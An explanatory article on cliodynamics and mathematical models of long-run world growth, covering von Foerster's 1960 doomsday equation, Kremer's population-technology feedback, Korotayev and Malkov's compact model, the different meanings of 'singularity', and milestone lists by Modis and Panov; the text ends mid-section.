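# Cliodynamics and the singularity: what mathematical models of long-run growth can and cannot show

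## What cliodynamics is, and what a singularity means in a growth model

Cliodynamics is the study of history through mathematical models that researchers test against historical databases. It covers the rise, fall or spread of things such as populations, empires and religions over centuries. Its best-known work concerns the causes of political breakdown in individual states. In another line of work, researchers treat humanity as a single system and fit growth curves to thousands of years of its population, output or technology. The resulting equations have values that become infinite at some date, often in the 2020s. Some people read such a date as a forecast of technological upheaval. Others read it as a sign that a long acceleration is ending, and others doubt that one curve fits the whole of history.

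### Where the field came from

Peter Turchin, a Russian-American scientist who trained as a zoologist, gave the field its name and much of its programme. According to a Russian-language profile, RIA Novosti's *Как обычный биолог предсказал крах Запада через 50 лет* (2026), he studied the population dynamics of forest animals for more than twenty years, felt by the late 1990s that he had answered most of the interesting questions, and turned to human society, which he saw as the most complex system of all. His book *Historical Dynamics* (2003) applied the natural sciences' mix of mathematical modelling and statistics to the rise and fall of states. In 2008 he called in the journal *Nature* for history to become an analytical and even a predictive science. He complained that scholars had proposed more than two hundred explanations for the fall of Rome and could not agree on which to reject,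 a complaint he still repeats in *Cliodynamics*, an overview on his website. A specialist journal, also named *Cliodynamics*, followed in 2010. In 2011 Turchin and his colleagues founded Seshat: Global History Databank, which collects comparable data on the social, political and economic organisation of past societies.

Turchin (2011), in *Toward Cliodynamics*, also uses an example from ecology to argue for mathematics in the study of history. In 1924 the ecologist Charles Elton reviewed records of lemmings, hares and mice, considered several explanations for the regular booms and crashes in their numbers, and settled on the climate. Two years later a colleague showed him an article by Vito Volterra, a mathematician who knew nothing about real animals but had written a simple model of predators and prey in which both populations go through cycles. Elton had never thought of that cause. Turchin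 concludes that unaided intuition can handle linear relationships but fails when several things feed back on one another. He therefore sees the complexity of societies as a reason to use mathematics, though many historians see it as a reason not to. His argument has some force, but Volterra's model only suggested a cause, and ecologists needed further modelling and experiments in the 1980s before they accepted it.

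Turchin also distinguishes scientific predictions from forecasts. The philosopher Karl Popper had argued that a predictive science of history is impossible because the course of history depends on future discoveries, which nobody can foresee. Turchin concedes most of this about the future. In his terms, a forecast assumes that a theory is correct and uses it to work out what will happen, whereas a scientific prediction is compared with observations to judge the theory. The observations can be centuries old, provided that nobody used them to build the theory. If one theory implies that some quantity in a past society was rising and a rival theory implies that it was falling, historians can check the archives to see which is right. By this standard a singularity date is a forecast. Testing the curve behind it requires new figures, or fitting the curve to one period of the past and checking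 it against another.

One example of a regularity in this work is the location of very large empires. Turchin collected 65 states from before 1800 that controlled more than a million square kilometres at their peak. More than 90 per cent of them lay in or next to the arid belt that runs from the Sahara to the Gobi, which suggests that steppe frontiers played a part in forming such empires.

Cliodynamics is easily confused with two neighbouring fields, cliometrics and Big History. Cliometrics is the quantitative economic history that arose in the United States in the early 1960s. Its most famous book, Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman's *Time on the Cross* (1974), measured the efficiency of slave plantations. In *The Rise and Fall of Cliometrics, and the Coming Rise of Cliodynamics*, Turchin says that the older name influenced his own, but that it suggested measurement and he wanted a word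 for the mechanisms of change. He attributes the decline of cliometrics to academic fashion, though he is not a neutral source, since he founded a successor field. Big History covers the whole past, from the Big Bang to the present, as one story of growing complexity. It is defined by its scale and narrative, and can be practised without equations. It overlaps with cliodynamics when someone models that story mathematically. Korotayev, a Russian scholar who works on mathematical models of world history, does this when he describes the growth of complexity on Earth over a few billion years with very simple functions and places the result within Big History.

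### Two branches

The older questions of cliodynamics concern cycles of instability in individual states. The sociologist Jack Goldstone laid the groundwork in 1991 with a book on revolutions in the early modern world. Turchin and Sergey Nefedov extended the approach in *Secular Cycles* (2009), a study of agrarian states in which a century or so of expansion gave way to long stagnation and decline. Collins (2012), in *Cliodynamics and complexity*, quotes a *Nature* report that lists the main variables as population numbers, social structure, state strength and political instability. Roughly, population grows until there is not enough work for everyone, and ordinary incomes stagnate. The number of educated and ambitious people outgrows the number of high positions, so some of them turn against the system. The state's costs rise while its revenue falls. Upheaval follows, and the cycle begins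 again. Turchin's forecast of American unrest around 2020 belongs to this branch, in which the typical curve rises and then falls, and nothing grows to infinity.

Claims about a singularity come from the other branch, which treats the whole world as one system and looks for the trend beneath the cycles. Andrey Korotayev, Artemy Malkov and Daria Khaltourina set out its basic equations in 2006 in *Introduction to Social Macrodynamics*. The "compact macromodels" of the book's subtitle describe the growth of the entire world with a handful of variables. A forerunner was the equation for world population that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published in 1960.

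The two branches study different subjects, but they are not rival camps. Korotayev and his co-authors also wrote about secular cycles, Turchin and Korotayev have published together on population and warfare, and Goldstone and Korotayev have jointly edited the field's journal since 2024. But success in one branch lends little support to the other, because researchers can test a theory of state breakdown on dozens of states, while a model of world population has only one case.

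Peter Turchin's books deal with states, empires and human cooperation. He once answered a blog reader's question about the pace of technology in a single line, calling rapid development a source of problems that could also be a source of solutions, but this doesn't forecast a singularity. Two other Turchins appear in the singularity literature. Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks to human survival, has cited the convergence of hyperbolic models around 2025–2030 as one reason to expect human-level artificial intelligence early. Valentin Turchin, Peter's father, wrote in the 1970s about evolution as a series of leaps to new levels of organisation.

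### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

Let N be the size of a population and t the time in years. Then dN/dt is the number of people the population gains per year. The growth curves discussed here differ in how dN/dt depends on N.

In **exponential growth** the yearly gain is a fixed share of the population:

dN/dt = rN, with the solution N = N₀e^(rt)

Here r is the growth rate and N₀ the starting size. Each doubling takes the same time, about 70 years at 1 per cent a year. Pedersen points out in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* that an exponential becomes enormous but never reaches infinity in a finite time.

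**Logistic growth** adds a ceiling, K:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

While N is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the curve looks exponential. As N nears K, the term shrinks towards zero and growth slows to a stop. The curve is shaped like a stretched S. It is steepest at the inflection point, where N is half of K and the yearly gain begins to fall.

In **hyperbolic growth** the growth rate itself rises in proportion to the size already reached:

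dN/dt = N²/C

C is a constant, and dividing both sides by N gives the growth rate, N/C, so doubling the population doubles the percentage growth. The usual reason for expecting this of humanity is the population–technology feedback, in which more people produce more inventions, which allow more people to live. The Slate Star Codex essay *1960* describes this as a slightly larger generation making slightly more advances, so that the next generation grows slightly faster than the last.

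The equation takes three lines to solve. First move everything with N to one side:

dN/N² = dt/C

Integrating both sides gives −1/N = t/C + a constant. If one writes that constant as −t*/C, the equation becomes 1/N = (t* − t)/C, and turning both sides over yields

N = C/(t* − t)

The singularity date is t*. As t approaches t*, the denominator shrinks to zero and N grows without limit. The date depends only on the starting point and C. If the population is N₀ at time t₀, then t* = t₀ + C/N₀. For example, if C is 200 billion person-years and the population starts at 1 billion, t* is 200 years after the start.

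| Years left before t* | Population (billions) | Growth per year | Years until it doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 100 |
| 100 | 2 | 1% | 50 |
| 50 | 4 | 2% | 25 |
| 25 | 8 | 4% | 12.5 |
| 12.5 | 16 | 8% | 6.25 |

Each doubling takes half of the remaining time, and so half as long as the doubling before it. If the first takes 100 years, the next ones take 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, and the total never exceeds 200 years. An infinite number of doublings therefore fits into a finite period, and mathematicians call the end of that period a finite-time singularity. The formula is useless beyond that point because t* − t becomes negative, which makes the population negative too.

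N can also stand for something other than population. In *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev apply the same formula to the pace of technological growth over the past 40,000 years and report an R² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Smooth curves that only rise tend to fit one another closely whatever their causes, so this result is less decisive than it sounds.

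The exponent doesn't have to be exactly 2 either. In the more general equation dN/dt = aN^(1+B), where a is a constant, B = 0 gives exponential growth and B = 1 gives strictly hyperbolic growth. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an essay posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that any B above zero still sends the curve to infinity at a finite date, and estimates that B is about 0.55 for gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) since 10,000 BCE. At that value, each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the one before, compared with half as long when B = 1. Economists call growth superexponential whenever its percentage rate keeps rising. This includes some growth that never reaches infinity at a finite date, such as growth whose percentage rate rises by a fixed amount each century.

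### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" has at least three senses in this literature, and authors switch between them. In the mathematical sense, it means the infinity at t*, where the formula N = C/(t* − t) divides by zero. Physicists use it in much the same way for the interior of a black hole, where, as *Is This the Singularity?* explains, the equations for curved spacetime stop making sense, the physical counterpart of dividing by zero.

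A technological singularity is a predicted break in history caused by machines that match or exceed human intelligence. The idea draws on the mathematician John von Neumann's remark that accelerating technology seemed to be bringing humanity towards "some essential singularity", and on I. J. Good's notion of an "intelligence explosion", in which clever machines design cleverer ones. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman machine intelligence within thirty years and used the word for the point at which we would have to discard existing models of human affairs. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name to mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value tends to infinity. The technological sense of the word is a metaphor based on the mathematical one.

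In the remaining, more modest sense, a singularity is a date by which one pattern of growth must have given way to another. Korotayev reads his fitted dates this way. He sees no reason to expect an unprecedented acceleration near the singularity point, and better grounds for treating it as an inflection point, after which global evolution slows over the long term.

The word "singularity" causes much confusion because researchers use it for different things. Askar Akaev, a professor at Moscow State University who has written with Korotayev, says in an interview, Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Аскар Акаев*, that human-level artificial intelligence will arrive in 2027–2029 and open a period of radical uncertainty lasting 15 to 20 years. He calls this the technological singularity. Technology Networks' *Have Technological Advances Peaked?*, an interview with Korotayev, reports that he and his colleagues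 expect the "technological singularity" in 2106 and don't think it will be the high point of progress. The two dates are therefore not rival estimates of one event.

### Why an infinite value does not imply a technological break

No population or economy can be infinite, so one that follows a hyperbolic curve with a singularity at date t* must leave the curve before t*. The mathematics alone implies that it must leave, but not how. It might collapse, level off, or settle into ordinary exponential growth.

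A small change to the equation makes the point. Give hyperbolic growth a ceiling, as in the logistic case:

dN/dt = (N²/C)(1 − N/K)

With C still at 200 billion person-years and K at 10 billion people, a population of half a billion grows by 0.24 per cent a year, against 0.25 per cent on the pure hyperbola. Estimates of ancient population are too imprecise to distinguish the two rates. If both curves start at 1 billion, the pure hyperbola goes to infinity after 200 years. The population limited by K passes that date without any unusual change. It is then a little under 5 billion and growing at about 1.2 per cent a year, which is close to its maximum rate, and its growth later slows.

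One known way for human populations to leave the curve is the demographic transition, in which death rates and then birth rates fall as societies modernise. Population grows fastest when death rates have fallen but birth rates have not, and growth slows once birth rates fall too. Akaev dates the turn in world birth rates to the early 1960s and describes it as a change of path that no government ordered.

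The mathematical and technological singularities also differ in subject matter. The variable in a population equation is a number of people. Inferring superhuman machines from an infinity in that number requires a further premise about what drives growth and what could replace it, which the fitted curve cannot provide. A forecast of a technological break also doesn't need an infinity. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the idea, puts the Singularity in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his reasoning as a forecast that a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s, the latter being his estimate for all living human brains combined. His date marks when computing power crosses a threshold, and every quantity in the calculation stays finite.

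## The hyperbolic law of world population and the feedback behind it

In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois published a hyperbolic curve fitted to world population. In 1993 an economist derived the same equation from assumptions about land, food and inventions, which made the curve more convincing by explaining why growth should follow it. Later models added the world's economic output. Together these works make the strongest case that long-run growth follows a law with a known cause.

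### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in a department of electrical engineering, began their *Science* article "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" with the logistic curve, which biologists justify by competition for limited food and space. They accepted this reasoning for fruit flies in milk bottles but doubted that it applied to people. Creatures that cannot communicate well mostly compete with one another, they argued, whereas people can form coalitions. If people were linked strongly enough, humanity would resemble a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition might play better, and the growth rate would then rise with population.

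According to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, the biologist Raymond Pearl and others had earlier assumed logistic growth and predicted one maximum human population after another, but the actual population kept growing past each one.

Von Foerster and his colleagues made the growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), where k is a constant, and let the data decide its value. The solution is

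N = C/(t* − t)^k

When k is 1, this is ordinary hyperbolic growth. They found 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and left out any that seemed to be copied from another source. They then chose the constants by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. This gave C as 179 ± 14 billion, t* as 2026.87 ± 5.5 years, and k as 0.990 ± 0.009. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. The value of k is striking because nothing had forced it to be close to 1.

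The exact date was a joke. A point 0.87 of the way through 2026 falls on 13 November, a Friday and von Foerster's birthday, but an uncertainty of five and a half years in either direction makes the day meaningless. The article has other jokes of this kind. Running the equation backwards, the three dated a lone "Adam" to 200 billion years ago and remarked that not even astronomers had proposed a universe that old. They also calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This last claim is more than a joke because it amounts to a test of the curve on later periods, but the article gives the results without the working.

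The infinity at t* was not meant literally. One year before t*, the equation implies growth of 99 per cent a year, or about one birth a year for every living person, men and infants included. The three believed the trend would have to break, and they wanted people to break it deliberately. They argued that humanity had always found the technology to feed itself, so its descendants would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold families to just over two children, which at the time meant roughly halving the birth rate.

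The press mostly enjoyed the date. Two weeks later, Science News ran the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* introduced von Foerster as the latest person to warn of extinction, although he did so with "earnest and scholarly equations". Walt Kelly drew three cartoons about it.

Scientists argued about the equation for years. "Doomsday" (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961) opened an exchange of letters that filled eleven pages of *Science* and ended with a reply from von Foerster, Mora and Amiot. A second batch of letters followed that year. The disagreement was partly about method. Demographers build projections from birth and death rates, and they generally assumed that growth would stabilize. In von Foerster's equation, the growth rate depends only on the total number of people. Its defenders thought demographers were overlooking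 people's ability to increase the available resources by communicating. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot replied again in 1962 with "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". The cybernetician Stuart Umpleby later took their side. His list in *Papers on World Population* includes his own 1987 article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and a 1990 article that calls the dispute a scientific revolution in demography.

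### Checking the curve by hand

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, puts the singularity of von Foerster's function near 2027. A simplified version sets k to exactly 1 and gives the population in millions:

N = 215,000/(2027 − t)

For the year 1000, with 1,027 years remaining, the formula gives 215,000 million divided by 1,027, or about 209 million people. Kremer (1993) compiled a table of historical estimates in *Population Growth and Technological Change* that can be compared with this figure.

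| Year | Simplified curve (millions) | Estimate in Kremer (millions) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 170 | −38% |
| 1000 | 209 | 265 | −21% |
| 1500 | 408 | 425 | −4% |
| 1900 | 1,693 | 1,625 | +4% |
| 1970 | 3,772 | 3,693 | +2% |

From 1500 to 1970 the population grew almost ninefold, and a formula with only two constants stays within about 4 per cent of these figures. The formula does much worse for the first millennium, but this has little effect on a least-squares fit, which measures errors in numbers of people rather than percentages. The error for 1000 is 56 million people, compared with 79 million for 1970, but it is ten times as large in proportion to the population.

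The simplified curve also differs slightly from the 1960 equation. With its original constants, that equation gives about 3,280 million for 1970, 11 per cent below the actual population. In this sense, population was "ahead of schedule".

### Why the growth rate should rise with population

Von Foerster suggested the coalition without explaining why the growth rate should be proportional to population rather than, say, its square root. The economist Simon Kuznets had argued in 1960 that more people meant more potential inventors, and Rein Taagepera built the idea into models of world population in the 1970s. Kremer gave the best-known derivation, which needs three assumptions.

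The first concerns production. Output Y depends on the level of technology A, the number of people N and the amount of land L:

Y = A × N^α × L^(1−α)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly output responds to extra workers. Land is fixed, so L can be set to 1, and income per person is then

y = Y/N = A × N^(α−1)

The exponent α − 1 is negative. With the same technology, more people means less income for each, because they share the same land.

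Thomas Malthus supplied the second assumption. When income is above a certain subsistence level, population grows, and when it is below that level, population shrinks. In the simple version of the model this adjustment is immediate, so income always equals the subsistence level, which we can call s. Putting s in place of y and solving for N gives

N = (A/s)^(1/(1−α))

Technology therefore determines how many people can live. If α is two thirds, the exponent is 3, and doubling A allows eight times as many people.

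The third assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people then make twice as many inventions, and everybody can use them, because an idea costs no more to invent when more people use it. Economists call such a good nonrival. If g is the research productivity of one person, technology grows at the rate

(dA/dt)/A = gN

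All that remains is to combine these. Taking logarithms of the equation for N and differentiating shows that the growth rate of population is 1/(1−α) times the growth rate of technology. Substituting gN for the latter gives

(dN/dt)/N = [g/(1−α)] × N

The percentage growth rate of population is proportional to population, which is the hyperbolic equation with C equal to (1−α)/g. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, illustrate this with a rise from 10 million people to 100 million. With ten times as many potential inventors, the percentage growth rate is ten times as high, and it applies to ten times as many people, so the number added each year is a hundred times as large.

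In this model, explosive growth depends on Malthus's assumption, although his name is usually associated with stagnation. This assumption turns better technology into more people, and without it there would be no feedback loop. Living standards stay flat throughout, while the population grows with technology.

Kremer's model describes groups of people who share technology, which is his answer to the objection that large countries have not always been inventive and small ones are often rich. Belgium, for example, had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but could use inventions made anywhere. Kremer accepts that poor people may invent less, which would help explain low research productivity in China and India. Even so, when α is two thirds, a sudden rise in population would slow invention only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the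 cube of income. This problem disappears in the long run, because income per person stays constant in the model while population changes.

### What happens if ideas get harder to find

A more serious worry is the assumption that a given number of inventors always raises technology by the same percentage. The first inventions may have been the easy ones. Following the economist Charles Jones, Kremer therefore replaces the research equation with a more general one:

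dA/dt = g × N^ψ × A^φ

The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing technology affects further invention. In the simple model it is 1. When it is below 1, the same number of inventors produces smaller percentage improvements as technology advances, which is what people usually mean by ideas getting harder to find. The exponent ψ (psi) describes the effect of having more inventors. It is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work and above 1 if they benefit from specialising and from meeting in cities.

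Dividing by A gives a technology growth rate proportional to N^ψ/A^(1−φ). Under the Malthusian assumption A is proportional to N^(1−α), so we can replace A and find that the growth rate of population is proportional to N^B, where

B = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ)

This is B in the general growth equation, so the blow-up still occurs as long as B is above zero, which means ψ must be greater than (1−α)(1−φ). The table shows what this means when ψ is 1 and α is two thirds.

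| φ | B | What happens to population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Each doubling takes half as long as the one before |
| 0 | 2/3 | Each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before |
| −1 | 1/3 | Each doubling takes 79% as long as the one before |
| −2 | 0 | Ordinary exponential growth |
| −3 | −1/3 | The growth rate falls |

The blow-up disappears only if ideas get much harder to find. At φ = 0, every invention adds a fixed amount to technology, so the percentage gain shrinks each time. Population still reaches infinity, because when technology doubles, the number of inventors rises eightfold, which more than makes up for the greater difficulty.

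This result holds only while better technology produces more people. If population instead grows at a steady rate n regardless of technology, and φ is below 1, technology settles into a steady growth rate of ψn/(1−φ) and there is no singularity. Kremer uses this to show that the same research equation could describe both the distant past and the twentieth century. If modern technology grows at 2 per cent a year, population in the most technologically productive economies grows at 1 per cent, and B was 1 for most of history, then φ must be 2/5 and ψ must be 6/5. In his fuller model, population also responds to income with a delay, so incomes rise slowly, families eventually have fewer children, and the singularity does not occur.

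A rival explanation is that technology accelerates by itself, regardless of the number of inventors. In that case ψ is 0 and φ is 4, but B is still 1 and the population curve looks exactly the same. A good fit to the curve therefore cannot show that population was the cause. Kremer rejects this alternative because it implies that doubling technology makes its growth rate eight times as high. Technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War, but its growth rate had not risen by anything like that much. He concedes that φ might have been about 4 until recently and then dropped, but considers this less plausible than a model in which research requires people.

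### Testing the feedback

The simplest test is to plot the growth rate over each historical period against the population at its start. If the model is right, the points should lie on a straight line through zero. Kremer did this for 37 periods from one million BCE to 1990, with figures mostly from an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. He also tried other sources and ways of treating the periods.

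| Data | Extra growth per additional billion people (percentage points a year) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| All 37 periods | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Periods after 200 BCE | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| All periods, with longer ones given more weight | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Eleven periods of about 200 years | 1.11 | 0.85 |
| Edward Deevey's estimates | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Colin Clark's estimates | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| John Durand's estimates | 0.82 | 0.98 |

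The line for all 37 periods passes almost exactly through zero. Its slope, 0.52 per cent growth a year for each billion people, corresponds to a C of about 191 billion, close to the 179 billion in von Foerster's equation. When Kremer estimated B directly, he obtained values well above zero, between 0.91 and 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether he included the years after 1960.

Random errors in the figures do not explain this result. Underestimating the population at the start of a period makes growth over that period look too fast, so such errors make small populations appear to grow quickly, the opposite of the pattern. Kremer also points out that not every rising quantity would fit so well, since the calendar year has almost no explanatory power once population is in the regression. But he admits that an exponential function of the year, with a suitably chosen constant, can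 replace population. So the regressions are good evidence of acceleration and weaker evidence about its cause.

They also depend heavily on the modern period. Between the year 1 and 1600, population rose from 170 million to 545 million, and the fitted slope implies annual growth rising from 0.09 to 0.29 per cent. The actual average was 0.073 per cent, lower than the slope implies at any point in the period. Growth had still accelerated somewhat, from an average of 0.037 per cent over the previous ten thousand years. Disasters partly explain the slow growth. The Black Death killed a third of Europe's people, and China's population fell from 115 million to 86 million during the Mongol conquests.

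Regions that developed in near isolation provide a different kind of evidence. At the end of the Ice Age, around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between continents. The Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania then remained largely isolated from one another until about 1500. If they began with similar technology and population densities, the largest region had the most inventors and should have advanced fastest.

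| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |

Kremer finds that regions with more land had more advanced technology in 1500. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, with their farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked several mainland tools, such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On the much smaller Flinders Island, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. By chance alone, four regions would fall in this order one time in 24, and all five one time in 120.

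This is the best evidence that population itself matters, because if growth had accelerated only with time, it would have done so equally in all regions. But there are only five cases, and a big continent has other advantages. It is likely to have more plants and animals that people can domesticate, for instance, so land area may have helped through farming as well as through the number of inventors.

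The model fits the densities less well than their ranking. To reproduce the density of the Old World, the growth rate would have to rise by 3.35 percentage points for each additional billion people, more than six times the slope in the main regression. With that value, the model predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, compared with an estimate of 0.36. Kremer raises the prediction to about 0.2 by starting with a larger population and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. He reasonably regards any rough agreement as surprising in so crude a model, but the comparison supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

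### Adding output: the compact model

Kremer's simple model keeps everyone at subsistence, so it cannot describe rising incomes. Korotayev and Malkov use the same feedback to describe population and gross world product together for the years 1 to 1973. Their main variable is surplus, S, which is income per person above m, the amount at which population neither grows nor shrinks. They set m at 440 dollars a year, in 1990 prices adjusted for what money buys in each country. The model consists of two equations:

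dN/dt = aSN

dS/dt = bNS

In the first equation, the growth rate of population is proportional to surplus. This describes the early part of the demographic transition, when a little more income buys better food and healthier conditions. The death rate then falls before the birth rate does. Among countries with incomes between 440 and 3,500 dollars in 1960, richer ones tended to have lower death rates, with a correlation of −0.63. Worldwide, the correlation between surplus and population growth was 0.96 between the years 1 and 1973. Above about 3,500 dollars, birth rates fall sharply and the equation no longer holds.

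The second equation is less obvious, and it depends on surplus being proportional to population. Better technology raises income per person, and population growth lowers it by putting more people on the same land. When technology improves faster, surplus rises until population is growing fast enough to cancel the gain. Surplus therefore settles at a level proportional to the growth rate of technology. That rate is proportional to population, by the argument about inventors, so S = qN for some constant q.

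Putting qN in place of S in the first equation gives dN/dt = aqN², and population grows hyperbolically. S is a fixed multiple of N, so it does too. GWP is the number of people multiplied by income per person:

GWP = mN + SN

The part mN is what people need to maintain their numbers. The other part, SN, is the total surplus. Since N = C/(t* − t) and S = qN,

SN = qC²/(t* − t)²

This is a quadratic hyperbola, in which the remaining time is squared. When the time left before t* halves, population doubles and the total surplus quadruples. As incomes rise, surplus makes up a growing share of GWP, so GWP gets closer to this curve.

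Korotayev and Malkov compared both kinds of curve with estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, after replacing his income figure for the year 1000.

| Data for 1–1973 | Curve | R² | Fitted t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Simple hyperbola | 0.9991 | 2014 |
| Population | Quadratic hyperbola | 0.9963 | 2065 |
| GWP | Simple hyperbola | 0.9956 | 1987 |
| GWP | Quadratic hyperbola | 0.9986 | 2005.56 |

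In each case, the curve the theory predicts fits better. The calculated date for GWP is Saturday, 23 July 2005, and Korotayev and Malkov joke that von Foerster could have announced an "economic doomsday" for that day if he had had the data. The relationship between GWP and population also supports the theory. A quadratic curve fits it with an R² of 0.998, compared with 0.876 for a straight line.

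The fit is less secure than it looks from these figures. All four curves in the table have an R² above 0.995, yet the dates for population differ by 51 years and those for GWP by almost 19. The theory also requires population and GWP to share a single t*, whereas the preferred curves put it in 2014 and 2005. A curve with a very high R² can also have a very large error in some years. The quadratic hyperbola describes the last two centuries before 1973 well, but for the year 1 it gives a GWP of about 4 billion dollars, while Maddison's estimate is 102.5 billion. It is so far off because it describes only the surplus, and almost all output at that time was needed for subsistence.

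The two-equation model handles this better because it calculates the subsistence part separately. Korotayev and Malkov started it in the year 1 with 231 million people and a surplus of 4.225 dollars each, and ran it forward one year at a time. They report an R² of 0.9986 for GWP and 0.992 for population. However, the constants as printed do not reproduce this result. With a = 0.000011383 and b = 0.96a, the equations reach infinity around the year 1600. Reducing a by about a fifth moves that date to the early twenty-first century, so this may only be a misprint. The starting surplus is also very sensitive to the choice of m, the subsistence level. Maddison's figure of 400 dollars would make the surplus in the year 1 ten times as large, at 44 dollars. Korotayev and Malkov use a higher figure because complex societies need roads, courts and armies merely to maintain themselves, but nobody has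 measured this cost for the first century.

Historians have a more basic objection to all of these models, which is that the world was not one society. Before 1500, people in places such as Tasmania, Hawaii and Central Asia had no contact with one another, so it is hard to see how they could have formed von Foerster's coalition. Korotayev and Malkov think that social scientists were right to dismiss earlier models on this ground, because the modelers, mostly physicists, never answered it. Korotayev and Malkov answer that the curve describes a "World System" that began in West Asia with the origins of farming and soon included most of humanity. Wheat, cattle, the plough, the wheel and iron-working spread across North Africa and Eurasia, and by the end of the first millennium BCE similar societies stretched from the Atlantic to the Pacific. Inventions travelled that far, though bulk goods did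 not, and the feedback depends only on the spread of inventions.

Kremer's figures support this reply. Around 1500 the Old World had about 97 per cent of the people in his table, although he notes that his estimate for the Americas is low. Tasmania's few thousand inhabitants could hardly affect the total. A slow exchange of ideas is enough for a model that covers thousands of years, but it is less clear that it is enough for one in which a birth anywhere immediately adds to the world's inventors.

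The two sets of tests also share much of their evidence. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Maddison relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for all his estimates before 1500, and Kremer used their figures in his main regression. If those early numbers are wrong, the error affects both sets of tests.

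## Fitting a singularity to lists of evolutionary milestones

Estimates of ancient population are uncertain and go back no further than early humans. Another way to measure acceleration is with a milestone series, a dated list of major turning points in the history of life and humanity. If the gaps between turning points keep shrinking, change is speeding up, and the dates show by how much. Two men, one in Geneva and one in Moscow, drew up such lists separately, and both lists yield almost the same hyperbola as world population. This agreement persuaded Korotayev, who had doubted both lists, but much of it would appear in almost any list whose gaps shrink steadily towards the present.

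### The two lists

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Theodore Modis set out to forecast the growth of complexity. Because complexity has no agreed unit, he assumed that his turning points were all equally important, so that the spacing between them could serve as a relative measure. He collected thirteen sets of dates from sources that included a book by the astronomer Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, a museum timeline and a private communication from the biochemist Paul Boyer. From these he made a list of 27 milestones that runs from the formation of the Milky Way to the Internet, with the Big Bang in front. Kurzweil reprinted the list without the Big Bang in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), under the name "Canonical Milestones".

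Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist, presented his list at an astronomy seminar in Moscow in November 2003. It has 20 entries, which he called phase transitions or biospheric revolutions. Many of the early ones are crises in which one group of organisms dies out and another takes the lead, as when mammals replaced the dinosaurs. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, reproduces both lists. These are some of the entries that roughly correspond:

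| Turning point | Modis | Panov |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | 4 billion years ago |
| Oxygen in the atmosphere | 2 billion years ago | 1.5 billion years ago |
| Cambrian explosion of animal life | 430 million years ago | 590–510 million years ago |
| End of the dinosaurs | 54.6 million years ago | 66 million years ago |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million years ago | 2.0–1.6 million years ago |
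| Farming | 11,000 years ago | 12,000–9,000 years ago |
| Printing and the Renaissance | 539 years ago | 1450–1550 |
| Steam power | 225 years ago | 1830–1840 |
| Mid-twentieth century | 50 years ago (DNA, transistor, nuclear energy) | 1950 (information revolution) |
| Latest entry | 5 years ago (Internet, human genome) | 1991 (collapse of the Communist bloc) |

Modis counts back from the year 2000. The lists are less alike than the table makes them look, and for long periods they hardly match. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven. Only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date in both lists. Some of the dates differ because Modis combines several events into one milestone. For example, he groups the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs with the first primates, so his date for it is about 11 million years later than Panov's.

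### From gaps to a rate

Kurzweil plotted the time from each milestone to the next, which falls towards zero. Panov instead used the macrodevelopment rate, the number of milestones per year, which is one divided by that time in years. In Modis's list, writing and the first large civilizations come 6,093 years after farming, so the rate for that period is 1/6,093, or about 0.00016 milestones a year. The Internet comes 45 years after the milestone of 1950, which gives a rate of 0.022.

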